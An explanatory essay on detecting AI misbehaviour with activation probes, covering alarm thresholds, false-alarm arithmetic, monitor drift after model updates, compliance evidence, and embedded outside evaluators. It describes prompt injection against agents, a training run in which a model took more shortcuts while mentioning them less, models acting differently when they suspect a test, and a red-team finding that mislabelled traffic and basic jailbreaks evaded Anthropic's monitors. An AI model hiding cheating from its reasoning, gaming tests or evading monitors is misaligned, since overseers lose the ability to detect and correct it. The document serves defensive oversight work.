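A probe produces a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be to trigger a response. AUROC helps little with this decision because it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no operator could use in practice. Suppose all the attacks on a service score higher than 92 per cent of harmless conversations and lower than the other 8 per cent. The AUROC is 0.92, which is high, but any threshold low enough to catch an attack also flags at least 8 per cent of harmless conversations. An operator who can tolerate flagging only 5 per cent will therefore catch no attacks.

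### An AUROC of 0.922 and no detections

Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a real case of this on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection attacks, which hide instructions in the text that a tool returns to an AI agent. A small Qwen model attempted each task ten times. Monitors read its activations just after it received the hidden instructions and predicted whether it would follow them. One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. But at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5 per cent of tasks, it caught none of the 38 tasks in which the model followed the hidden instructions at least once.

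Gao had set the threshold using 100 other tasks, taking the highest score among the safe attempts at each and choosing the second-highest of those 100 scores. No successful attack in the test scored above this threshold. The monitor also raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have worked better, but an operator has to choose the threshold before seeing the attacks.

Gao's two main activation monitors had the opposite problem. One read the activation at the last token of the request, and the other combined this with a text monitor. At thresholds meant to give 10 per cent false alarms, they raised false alarms on 18.7 and 20.0 per cent of tasks. If the test tasks had resembled the ones used to set the thresholds, a rate of 18.7 per cent or more would have occurred only about once in 600 tries. The agent and the code were unchanged, but something about the tasks was different. The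 text monitor alone also gave 20.0 per cent false alarms and caught the same 22 of 38 tasks as the combined monitor, so adding activations did not improve the results here.

The test was small, with 38 unsafe tasks, just under the minimum of 40 Gao had set in advance. Allowing ten attempts per task also made it deliberately hard. With one attempt and a recalibrated threshold, the combined monitor's false alarm rate was 11.8 per cent, much closer to the target.

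### Three levels of claim

Gao distinguishes three claims that people often run together when they report a good probe:

- *Representation accessibility* means that a probe can use the activations to rank cases it has never seen. A good AUROC on held-out data supports this claim.
- *Restricted predictive value* means that the activations improve on a competent monitor that sees the same text at the same moment.
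- *Alarm-policy validity* means that a threshold fixed in advance catches enough real cases, with an acceptable number of false alarms, under the conditions in which the operator will use it.

None of Gao's four test settings supported a claim of alarm-policy validity. AgentDojo and a benchmark of web-browsing agents supported only representation accessibility. The other two, recognising high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, supported restricted predictive value. On high-stakes requests, adding activations to a simple text monitor raised detection from 37.8 to 64.2 per cent at the 5 per cent setting. The gain is large, but the text monitor looked only at words and would have been easy to beat. Gao's requirement of 80 per cent detection at both the 5 and the 10 per cent setting is arbitrary. A monitor that catches 72 per cent of cases, as the refusal monitor did at the 5 per cent setting,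 could still be useful for choosing transcripts to read.

The model computes its activations from the text, so a perfect predictor that read the same text could do as well as a probe. A probe's clear gain over a text monitor therefore doesn't show that the activations contain information missing from the text. But no perfect predictor exists in practice, and a probe may need the least compute to extract the information.

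### False alarms per task

An agent may work through many steps on one task, and a monitor may check each of them. If each check of harmless work has a false positive rate p, and the n checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a 5 per cent false-positive rate on each check and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm during a harmless task is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40.1 per cent, with ten checks and 64.2 per cent with 20. An operator who read "5 per cent false positives" in the probe's documentation could end up interrupting two in five harmless tasks when each task is checked ten times.

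Real checks are rarely independent. The probe may go off at every step of a task about computer security and at no step of one about gardening. Depending on how the errors cluster, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks could be anywhere from 5 to 50 per cent, so the rate per check isn't enough to set the threshold. A better method is to run the monitor on complete harmless tasks, record the highest score in each, and set the threshold from those scores, which already reflect the clustering.

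### How many harmless samples a threshold needs

Suppose an operator collects m independent harmless tasks and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. If the true false positive rate at that threshold were above α, each harmless task would have had a chance of more than α of scoring higher. The chance that all m scored no higher would then be less than (1 − α)ᵐ. To have 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no more than α, the operator needs this chance to be 5 per cent or less:

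m ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − α)

This gives 59 samples for a false positive rate of 5 per cent, 299 for 1 per cent and 2,995 for 0.1 per cent. Ten attempts at the same task, or ten versions of the same prompt, count as one sample. The samples must also resemble the traffic the monitor will run on, which is the condition that failed on AgentDojo.

These are bare minimums. When the threshold is the highest of 59 scores, one odd but harmless task can push it so high that the monitor catches almost nothing. With more samples, the operator can set the threshold below a few of the highest scores. Gao's refusal test had 372 harmless samples, which allowed a threshold at the twelfth-highest score for the 5 per cent setting. The web-browsing test had only 23, and certifying even a 10 per cent false-alarm rate takes 29, so Gao set no threshold for it despite an AUROC of 0.874. A monitor without a threshold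 raises no alarms, so a careless report could have claimed a perfect false-alarm rate.

### How many alarms are real

Harmful conversations are rare in most services, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. With π for the share of conversations that are harmful, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate:

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

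The table assumes a million conversations, of which 100 are harmful, and a monitor that detects 90 of them. Its last column also assumes that a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm.

| False positive rate | Harmless samples to certify it | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 49,995 | 0.2% | 4,174 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 |
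| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 | 8% | 91 |

At 5 per cent, reviewers would read more than 550 conversations for each real case, and would probably start to skim. At 0.1 per cent, they would read about 12. The table makes the stricter settings look better than they are, because raising a threshold also lowers the detection rate, as it did for Reflection AI's probe.

A second-stage language model reduces reviewers' load considerably. If it dismissed 99 per cent of the false alarms raised at the 5 per cent setting and kept 90 per cent of the real ones, reviewers would get about 580 alarms, 14 per cent of them real. The operator would need to certify the false positive rate of the two stages together.

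An operator can also choose the false positive rate based on how many alarms its reviewers can read. If they can read 500 a day and the service has a million conversations a day, the rate can be about 0.04 per cent. Certifying that rate takes about 7,300 harmless samples.

### How the Gemini team weighted its errors

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose the thresholds for their cyberattack probes by minimising a weighted average of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on hard negatives, which are harmless security questions that resemble attacks. The weight for missed attacks was originally 1, but they raised it because the probes missed too many. The table compares the results for the probe design they selected.

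| Error | Misses weighted 1 | Misses weighted 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.37% | 1.23% |
| Short harmless security questions flagged | 2.01% | 6.71% |
| Short attacks missed | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Disguised attacks missed | 69.61% | 42.46% |

Which column to use depends on how much harm each error does. The weights obscure this because they apply to rates rather than numbers of people. In the example with 100 harmful conversations in a million, one percentage point of false alarms is about 10,000 conversations, while ten percentage points of misses is 10 attacks. With weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses, these are equally bad, so an operator who adopts those weights accepts up to 1,000 false alarms to catch one more attack. If the weight for misses were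 1, the limit would be 200.

The same weights imply a different trade if attacks become rarer or more common. It would be better to agree on the trade first and then derive the weights. With F for the cost of a false alarm and M for the cost of a miss:

weight on false alarms / weight on misses = (F × harmless conversations) / (M × harmful conversations)

The selected probe also flags harmless security questions almost ten times as often as ordinary short prompts, so people who defend computer systems face many more false alarms than other users. Kramár and colleagues consider occasional false alarms on such questions acceptable. That seems reasonable if a flag only triggers a second check, but much less so if it blocks someone who is repairing a hospital's network. Their low weight on hard negatives didn't affect the threshold, because the data they used to set it contained none. An operator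 who cares about people doing defensive security work should include their prompts in that data.

### Retesting after a model update

A probe learns from one model's activations, but companies often change their models. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two small open models, updated the models in 12 ways and ran the unchanged probes again. After quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run, the probes' AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in only 1.9 per cent of tests. After fine-tuning, it fell that much in 43 to 54 per cent of tests, depending on the method, and in about 14 per cent it ended up below 0.70.

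Probes for private information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57 per cent of tests across all the updates, compared with 8 per cent for refusal probes. Fine-tuning a model to remove private information damaged the privacy probes most. A company that fixes a privacy fault in this way could therefore disable the monitor it would use to check whether the fix worked.

A small fall in AUROC can again come with a large fall in detection. For probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC was only 0.024, but the median detection rate at a 1 per cent false positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. The detection figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless examples, so a 1 per cent rate amounts to only one or two false positives.

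The information usually survives fine-tuning and only moves to a different direction in the activations. In a smaller set of tests, Duan repaired all 111 of the probes that needed it by realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labelled examples. Whether this works on frontier models is unknown. Duan recommends retesting probes by default after any fine-tuning, and found that information available before an update can help predict which probes will fail. A team with dozens of probes could check those first. The team should also recertify the threshold, since a repaired probe may rank cases well but give scores on a slightly different scale.

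### Checking a monitor in use

A monitor can become outdated even if the model stays the same, because users change what they ask for and companies add new products. The number of alarms is the easiest thing to watch. With a million conversations a day and a 0.1 per cent false positive rate, chance alone would seldom move the daily total of about 1,090 by more than 70. A larger change, after allowing for weekends and holidays, means that the traffic, the model or the monitor has changed, and it might mean that someone has started an attack.

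The number of alarms can stay steady even if the monitor stops catching attacks, because real attacks cause so few of them. The team can check for this by regularly sending test attacks through the live system. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of attacks, the rate measured with 100 test attacks will usually be within 6 percentage points of that. The test should include new kinds of attack, because the monitor may miss them even if it still catches older ones.

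Reading random conversations that the monitor did not flag is less informative than it seems. By the formula for certifying thresholds, a team that reads 2,995 of them and finds no harm can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are harmful. In a million conversations, that could still be nearly 1,000 missed cases, ten times the number of harmful conversations in the example. It is more efficient to sample heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere. If q is the chance that the team samples a given conversation, each harmful one it finds stands for about 1/q:

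estimated misses = Σ 1/q, over the harmful conversations found

If the team sampled one in ten conversations from a group and found two harmful ones, that would suggest about 20 misses in the group. The team still needs to sample some of the lowest-scoring conversations at random, because attacks that the probe doesn't recognise at all will be among them. A text monitor can read far more of these conversations than people can, and using one means that fewer users have a stranger read what they wrote.

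When the company learns of a missed attack from another source, such as a victim or the police, it should record the monitor's score for that attack in the incident log. A score just below the threshold suggests the threshold is too high. A very low score suggests the training examples lacked this kind of attack. If there is no score, the monitor was not connected to that part of the service, so a better probe would not have helped.

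### What an overseer should ask to see

A regulator or outside assessor can learn a good deal about a monitor without touching an activation. Gao wants operators to settle several things before a test, including what the monitor predicts, when it reads the activations, what counts as one case and what each alarm costs. An overseer could ask for these in writing, along with:

- the detection rate and false positive rate at the threshold in use, per conversation or task, for each kind of harm and each product;
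- the number of independent harmless samples behind the threshold, and when the company collected them;
- the number of false alarms the company will accept to catch one more attack, and who approved it;
- the dates of recent model updates and of the tests that followed them;
- the number of alarms last month, the share that were real, and how many are still waiting for review;
- the results from planted attacks and unflagged samples, including the failures;
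- every use of the monitor's scores in training the model or in choosing which version to release.

A company that can supply only an AUROC has probably not tested its alarm. Companies may most resist the request about training, because it concerns how they build their models, but the other figures can be misleading without that information.

### Training a model against its monitor

A company with a good detector of cheating will be tempted to use it in training. It could, for example, reward a model with

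reward = task score − λ × monitor score

where λ sets the size of the penalty. The model can reduce the penalty by not cheating or by cheating in ways the monitor doesn't detect. When cheating also raises the task score, undetected cheating earns the highest reward of all. A linear probe may be especially easy to defeat, because it reads a single direction among the thousands available in an activation. Training could shift the activations along that direction and leave the behaviour much as it was. The probe's score would fall, and the company would have lost its means of finding out why.

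Google has published evidence of a similar problem with written reasoning. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes an analysis of an existing small run, not part of any production model, in which training put direct pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. During training, terms associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

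If the features of the solutions are a good guide to the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common during this run, even though the model's words suggested that cheating had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning, talk of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to mention cheating less.

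This result concerns written text, not activations. Pressure on a model's words might leave a probe's signal intact, and the probe could then detect some of the shortcuts the model had stopped mentioning. Penalizing the model on the probe's own score would similarly reward it for evading the probe, but Google's run does not show whether a model would learn to do so, or how quickly.

Choosing between models by their monitor scores can also make the scores misleading, even if they are not part of the reward. If a company trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, that version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one whose bad behavior the monitor is worst at detecting. The company should therefore keep at least one monitor out of both training and selection, and compare the alarms with a direct check of what the model did, as Google did by examining the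 solutions.

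## Turning internal readings into evidence for a compliance decision

When a monitor raises an alarm, someone can usually resolve it by reading the conversation. A compliance decision is harder to support, because the company will look for every weakness in the evidence and may challenge the decision in court. A regulator can use legal powers to get access to a model's activations, but the readings only become evidence once somebody can explain which claim they bear on and how strongly.

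### An example of an evidence record

A good record starts with the claim being tested, worded so that the reading could contradict it. It includes basics such as the model version and the tool's error rates. It keeps the raw reading separate from any interpretation, because a later reviewer may accept the reading but reject the interpretation. It also lists other possible explanations and what the reading cannot show.

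The record below is invented. The company and the model do not exist, and none of the figures come from a real audit.

| Item | Entry (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Claim | Halden AI reports that its model Corvid 3 took a prohibited action in 14 of 1,000 test tasks, or 1.4 per cent. It claims that the rate would be at most 1 percentage point higher if the model did not suspect a test. |
| Model version | Release candidate 7, identified by the fingerprint of its weights, with the standing instructions of 3 March |
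| Tool and validation record | A linear probe for suspicion of a test. On 800 held-out transcripts from this version, it flagged 74 per cent of those in which the model voiced suspicion and 4 per cent of the rest. Nobody has measured its detection rate for unstated suspicion. |
| Raw reading | The probe flagged 310 of the 1,000 runs. The assessors repeated every task while steering the model away from the probe's direction, and prohibited actions rose from 14 to 41. |
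| Controls | With 39 random directions of the same size, the count never exceeded 22. Under the real steering, openly stated suspicion fell from 88 runs to 11, and scores on ordinary work fell by less than 1 point. |
| Rival explanations | The steering may have made the model less cautious in general. Against this, 24 of the 27 additional prohibited actions came from tasks the probe had flagged. Those tasks may also have been more tempting, which the assessors did not test. |
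| Confidence | The increase is 2.7 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.3 to 4.1. The assessors put the probability that the claim is false at about 85 per cent. |
| What the reading cannot show | Whether Corvid 3 has a hidden aim, how often it would take prohibited actions in real use, or how later versions behave |
| Use | The assessors asked Halden to withdraw the claim and repeat the tests with more realistic tasks. |

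The assessors are less confident than the interval alone would justify, because it accounts only for chance and they haven't ruled out one rival explanation. They checked the steering by counting how often the model openly stated suspicion. The probe's own score would have been a poor check, since steering a model away from a probe's direction automatically lowers that score.

The 85 per cent figure is the probability that Halden's claim is false, which is different from the probability that Corvid 3 is unsafe. A model that takes prohibited actions in 4.1 per cent of deliberately tempting tasks might be acceptable for some uses. The record justifies a correction and more tests, but to keep the model off the market, a regulator would need evidence about the harm those actions could do.

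### Why a finding and a clean result weigh differently

Halden's claim is about a rate, so one experiment can refute it. It is much harder to assess a claim that a model has no hidden aim. The formula for the share of alarms that are real also gives the probability of a hidden aim after a finding, if π now stands for the probability before the search. With d again for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, the probability after a clean result is:

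P(aim | clean result) = π(1 − d) / (π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f))

If a regulator starts with a 10 per cent probability that a model has a hidden aim, and the tool detects 60 per cent of hidden aims with a 5 per cent false positive rate, a finding raises the probability to about 57 per cent. A clean result lowers it only to about 4.5 per cent, because the tool misses four in ten hidden aims. A finding multiplies the odds by 12, while a clean result divides them by about 2.4. It would therefore take roughly three clean results to cancel one finding, and they would have to come from independent tools rather than three runs of the same one.

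| Detection rate | False positive rate | Probability after a finding | Probability after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 57% | 4.5% |
| 60% | 20% | 25% | 5.3% |
| 20% | 5% | 31% | 8.6% |
| 90% | 5% | 67% | 1.2% |

The value of a clean result depends almost entirely on the detection rate. In this example, the tool would have to detect more than 91 per cent of hidden aims for one clean result to bring the probability of a hidden aim below 1 per cent. The value of a positive finding also depends heavily on the false positive rate, so a company accused of concealment would be right to ask about that rate first.

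A 57 per cent probability that the model has the aim would not satisfy a regulator who wants to be 75 per cent sure before acting, but it would easily justify another test. If a behavioural test is eight times as likely to give the predicted result when the model has the aim as when it doesn't, getting that result raises the probability from 57 to 91 per cent. The test must use new scenarios, since repeating the behaviour that prompted the finding would add very little evidence.

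Nobody knows the detection or false positive rates for real models. Existing detection rates come almost entirely from tests on planted aims, which AuditBench suggests are a poor guide to natural ones. Measuring a false positive rate requires models known to have no hidden aim, and no one can certify that a frontier model has none.

There are also few frontier models. Even if a company had 20 that were known to be clean, and the tool flagged none of them, the false positive rate could still be as high as 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). At that rate, a finding would raise the probability that a model is not clean from 10 per cent to only 32 per cent.

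The 10 per cent starting point is also a judgement. Someone who starts at 1 per cent will reach about 11 per cent after the same finding. Assessors should therefore report ranges for d and f separately from their own starting probability, so that a regulator and a company that disagree about the starting probability can still debate the ranges.

### A language model as the reader of internal evidence

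A company or regulator may be tempted to have a language model turn such records into a report. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how a small model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, handles the evidence. The model had to identify the issues, such as who must do what, in each of 60 passages from AI laws and policy documents, including the EU AI Act, and cite evidence for its findings.

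Yoo had Qwen write 600 reports under ten conditions, keeping the passage and instructions the same and varying only the evidence. One condition supplied the passage alone. Another added surface evidence, meaning key sentences from the passage with short notes. Five each supplied the output of a single interpretability method, and one combined four kinds of internal evidence, including autoencoder features and steering results. A hybrid condition supplied both the surface evidence and the combined internal evidence. The last, a control, supplied the combined internal evidence from the wrong case without telling Qwen.

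The internal evidence came from another small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights, as it processed the passages. Five reviewers wrote reference answers before anyone saw the reports, then scored 240 reports from the four main conditions on scales from 1 to 5. "Grounding" is how well a report ties its main claims to the text of the passage. "Misuse" covers overreading, overciting or relying on irrelevant internal evidence, so a lower score is better.

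| Evidence supplied | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse | Citations per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 | 3.87 |
| Internal | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 10.13 |
| Surface and internal | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 | not given |
| Internal, from the wrong case | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 | 9.65 |

Internal evidence alone made the reports worse. Grounding fell from 4.52 to 3.25 and was lower in 53 of the 60 cases, although the reports cited far more evidence. The number of citations evidently does not indicate quality, since Qwen cited almost as much when the evidence belonged to another passage. Qwen seems to have favoured the evidence that was easiest to read. It cited 93 per cent of the available autoencoder labels but only 3 per cent of the steering results, even though steering was the only one of these methods that changed anything in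 the model.

Adding internal evidence to surface evidence raised usefulness slightly, from 4.68 to 4.92, with 17 reports better, 40 tied and 3 worse. The gain may have come from the amount of material, since the hybrid package held about 23 entries and surface evidence alone held 3. In a subset of 20 cases, two reviewers gave the same usefulness score only 53 per cent of the time. Misuse of internal evidence rose from 1.00 to 2.13, but part of this rise is built into the measure, because a report-writer with no internal evidence has none to misuse.

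The wrong-case control gave the most worrying result. All 60 reports got the worst possible score for misuse, yet 39 were largely correct about the passage. For example, a passage from Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms requires inspectors to keep secrets and lets the public file complaints. Qwen got part of this right but supported it with internal evidence about transparency from a different passage. Only 3 of the 39 reports warned that the evidence was weak. A supervisor who checked the conclusions but not the citations would have approved most of them.

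Yoo also patched Gemma's activations to test what they caused. On questions about whether wording imposes a duty, patching the final token at layers 7 and 8 recovered about 20 and 14 per cent, respectively, of the model's lost preference for the right answer. The effect disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt, and questions about who holds authority showed no effect at any layer. The test used only six pairs of prompts for each type of question. Even so, the results don't support the broad policy themes that kept appearing in Qwen's output.

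We can learn little from these results about whether internal evidence helps a safety audit. Both models are small, and the reports interpret policy passages. The text of those passages contains the answer, and Gemma's activations have no obvious bearing on it. In an audit for hidden aims, the answer may appear only in the activations. Yoo also did not test human auditors, and a stronger model might well notice mismatched evidence.

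Audit teams would still do well to copy the control by swapping in readings from a different model. If the report's conclusions don't change, the real readings contributed nothing, and the team should take them out of the report. The team could also limit each finding to the two or three entries it depends on, since Yoo found that larger packages were associated with more misuse but not with more usefulness.

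### Amodei and Nanda on how far to rely on interpretability

How much weight regulators should plan to give internal readings depends on how reliable the tools can become. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped for a kind of "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, fix any faults and scan it again, much as a doctor uses MRI before and after treatment. He expected these scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and releases its most capable models.

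Amodei argues for interpretability because behavioural tests are weak at detecting deception, and compares them to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and Amodei said he would bet strongly on a dependable scan within five to ten years. Much work remained, since Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts. Amodei opposed requiring scans by law at that stage because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability in testing.

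Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied soon afterwards that interpretability would not reliably find deception. Nanda had once believed it would, but now thought the argument for it held behavioural tests to a stricter standard than interpretability. Internal tools also miss things, and researchers have no independent record of a model's thoughts to check them against. Models seem to contain some clean structure and many rare, messy special cases. Nobody knows whether ruling out deception would require understanding 90 per cent of a model or 99.99 per cent. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the tools can't read.

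One reply is that people who understood 99.9 per cent of a model could run only that part and discard the rest. But existing explanations cover a much smaller share than that, and only of small parts of models. Nanda was more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model is misaligned than to show that it isn't, which fits the view that a finding is stronger evidence than a clean result.

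Nanda proposed keeping the tools as one layer among several. If a behavioural test and an internal tool each miss 40 per cent of hidden aims, and their misses are independent, together they miss 16 per cent, but if they miss the same cases, using both catches no more than using one. An internal tool can therefore be useful even if it is no more accurate than the behavioural test, as long as it misses different cases.

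Both have since moved towards nearer-term uses, though not the same ones. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes" and again argued for a portfolio of methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published that December, Nanda (2025) announced that his team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress using proxy tasks. Such progress is easier to check than a promise of full understanding, but a proxy task, like a planted behaviour, can stop resembling the danger it stands for without anyone noticing.

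Amodei seems to have kept the stronger view for longer. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026), a Chinese summary of an interview recorded in January 2026, says he sees mechanistic interpretability as the only reliable path to safe and controllable AI. That is the summary's paraphrase, and it goes further than the 2025 essay. In September, Amodei published an essay arguing for a slower pace of development. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) reports that the essay also argues for embedded outside evaluators. Amodei concedes in the essay that although Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a problem that better interpretability tools would not fix.

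Lindsey's reason for the Anthropic interpretability team's turn to near-term safety work also strengthens Amodei's original argument. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Behavioural methods may therefore be getting worse just as companies need them most. This would increase the need for internal tools without making them more accurate.

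The one large caveat to Nanda's forecast is that AI systems doing interpretability research might make breakthroughs nobody can predict. Regulators can allow for this by reviewing the tools' achievements about once a year. For a decision today, Nanda is more persuasive about scans that find nothing, and Amodei is more persuasive about the danger of relying on behaviour alone. Neither argument gives a regulator a reason to approve a model on the basis of a clean scan.

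### Assurance standards and safety cases

Other industries already have rules for evidence of uneven quality. Yoo notes that assurance standards require auditors to base their conclusions on sufficient and appropriate evidence. In ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance outside financial audits, sufficiency concerns the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness concerns its relevance and reliability. Fifty readings from one probe would all share that probe's errors, even if the quantity seemed sufficient.

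The standard also distinguishes two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for instance that a company's figures are fairly stated. For limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether anything came to their attention to suggest that the figures are wrong. At present, a search for a model's hidden aims could support limited assurance at most. Readers may still mistake "nothing came to our attention" for a finding that the model has no hidden aims, so the auditor should print the tool's detection rate on planted aims beside the conclusion.

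A safety case argues that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and a safety case is meant to accompany a system from the start of development until it is decommissioned. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers reusable templates that separate claims, arguments and evidence.

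In such a structure, Halden's evidence record would support the claim that the model's suspicion of being tested does not materially lower the reported rate. That claim would support another, that the test results are a fair guide to real use, and so on up to the claim that the model is safe to release. The assessors' finding would remove the support for the first claim, so every claim that depends on it would need new support. A new model version would have the same effect until someone repeated the experiment.

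*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports on an outside review of Google DeepMind's public argument that a model lacks the abilities it would need to scheme. The reviewers raised new concerns that materially affected the argument's scope and its usefulness for decisions. Arguments from inability will become harder to make as models improve. Developers will then have to argue that a capable model has no inclination to scheme, or that monitors would catch it, and both arguments would rely more on internal readings.

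The person who signs the decision has to understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, worry that companies under time pressure can use AI to produce coherent safety cases that nobody really understands. They propose that decision-makers state what they do and don't understand, and show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. For an internal reading, a good test question would be how the decision would change if the tool's false positive rate were 20 per cent instead of 5. Anyone relying on a 57 per cent probability that a positive result is correct should know that it would fall to 25 per cent.

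They also ask decision-makers to list "felicitous falsehoods", simplifications that are true enough for the decision at hand. For example, calling a probe's direction "the model's suspicion" is true enough for choosing which transcripts to read, but not for accusing a company of releasing a model that deceives its testers.

Barrett and colleagues tried their method on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code. They have not yet given the tests to a decision-maker. They found that such a customer would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model, but frontier developers do not currently supply one. Without it, the customer has to argue that its robots are safe while knowing very little about the model that programs them.

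### Compliance claims that readings can support now

| Company's claim | What internal readings can contribute now | What else the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a test did not materially lower the reported rate of misbehaviour | Strong evidence for or against, if steering suppresses the suspicion and the controls hold | More realistic versions of the tests |
| Our monitor catches a stated share of attacks | Direct evidence, because the monitor's scores are what the claim is about | Planted attacks and error rates at the threshold in use |
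| We found the cause of a fault and fixed it | A good lead, and some causal evidence | Training records, and a behavioural test of the fixed model |
| The model did not know that its action was prohibited | Some evidence against, if several tools agree | The full transcript and instructions |
| The model has no hidden aims | Very weak support from a clean result; a finding is a serious reason to investigate | Behavioural tests, training records and limits on what the model can do |

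The first two claims are the best suited to internal readings because they are narrow and someone can count the outcomes. A company that wants credit for its interpretability work should make its broader claims equally narrow and countable. Halden, for example, could replace the claim that Corvid 3 has no hidden aims with the claim that three named tools found none in the release version, and that each tool had found at least 60 per cent of the planted aims in models the tool's builders had never seen. A regulator could check that claim and decide how much weight to give it.

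## Independence, confidentiality and publication

A regulator will often have to rely on outside assessors to check a claim such as Halden's. At present the company usually chooses those assessors, decides what they can see and has some control over what they publish. Assessors who read a model's internals are more dependent on the company than assessors who only test the model's answers, because they can't get the activations anywhere else.

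### The agreements of autumn 2026

The current agreements follow a small pilot in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the monitors that Anthropic runs on its own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) report in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the research group GovAI, that changing a single setting made the monitoring system mislabel an agent's traffic, so it would probably never reach the monitors. The system also missed calls to subagents, and basic jailbreaks reliably fooled the monitors. METR called the labelling flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, which is a good argument for putting assessors on site.

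In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Anthropic's agreement with METR came first, in October. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners who work permanently inside large banks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team has company equipment and workspace. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, but gives them less access and weaker rights to publish.

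OpenAI then announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of the four published their own accounts, Apollo Research in an announcement of its pilot and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for the other two in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a post on the thezvi blog.

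| Assessor | People and length | Access | Scope | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, ongoing | Internal tools and non-public data, with permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | The risks of building Anthropic's models | Anthropic can require redactions |
| METR at OpenAI | A phase on alignment, with another planned on monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The two agree on the run, and METR sets priorities within it | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
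| Apollo Research | Six people, four months | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff | Four agreed claims about subversion | As for METR, with extra rules on what staff say |
| Transluce | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected alignment tests | OpenAI decides on any request for more | As for METR, and nothing about internal-only models |
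| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals, read with Goodfire's own platform | Monitoring, debugging and aligning training runs | Goodfire will publish findings as the work goes on |

Of OpenAI's four agreements, only Goodfire's mentions model internals. METR can generate text from checkpoints. Transluce has built tools that read neurons and may use some of its own tools on OpenAI's models, but its terms don't promise it access to activations. METR's access at Anthropic might extend to activations, since it includes internal tools. However, METR's first reports since the agreement concern how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research, which can be studied without probes.

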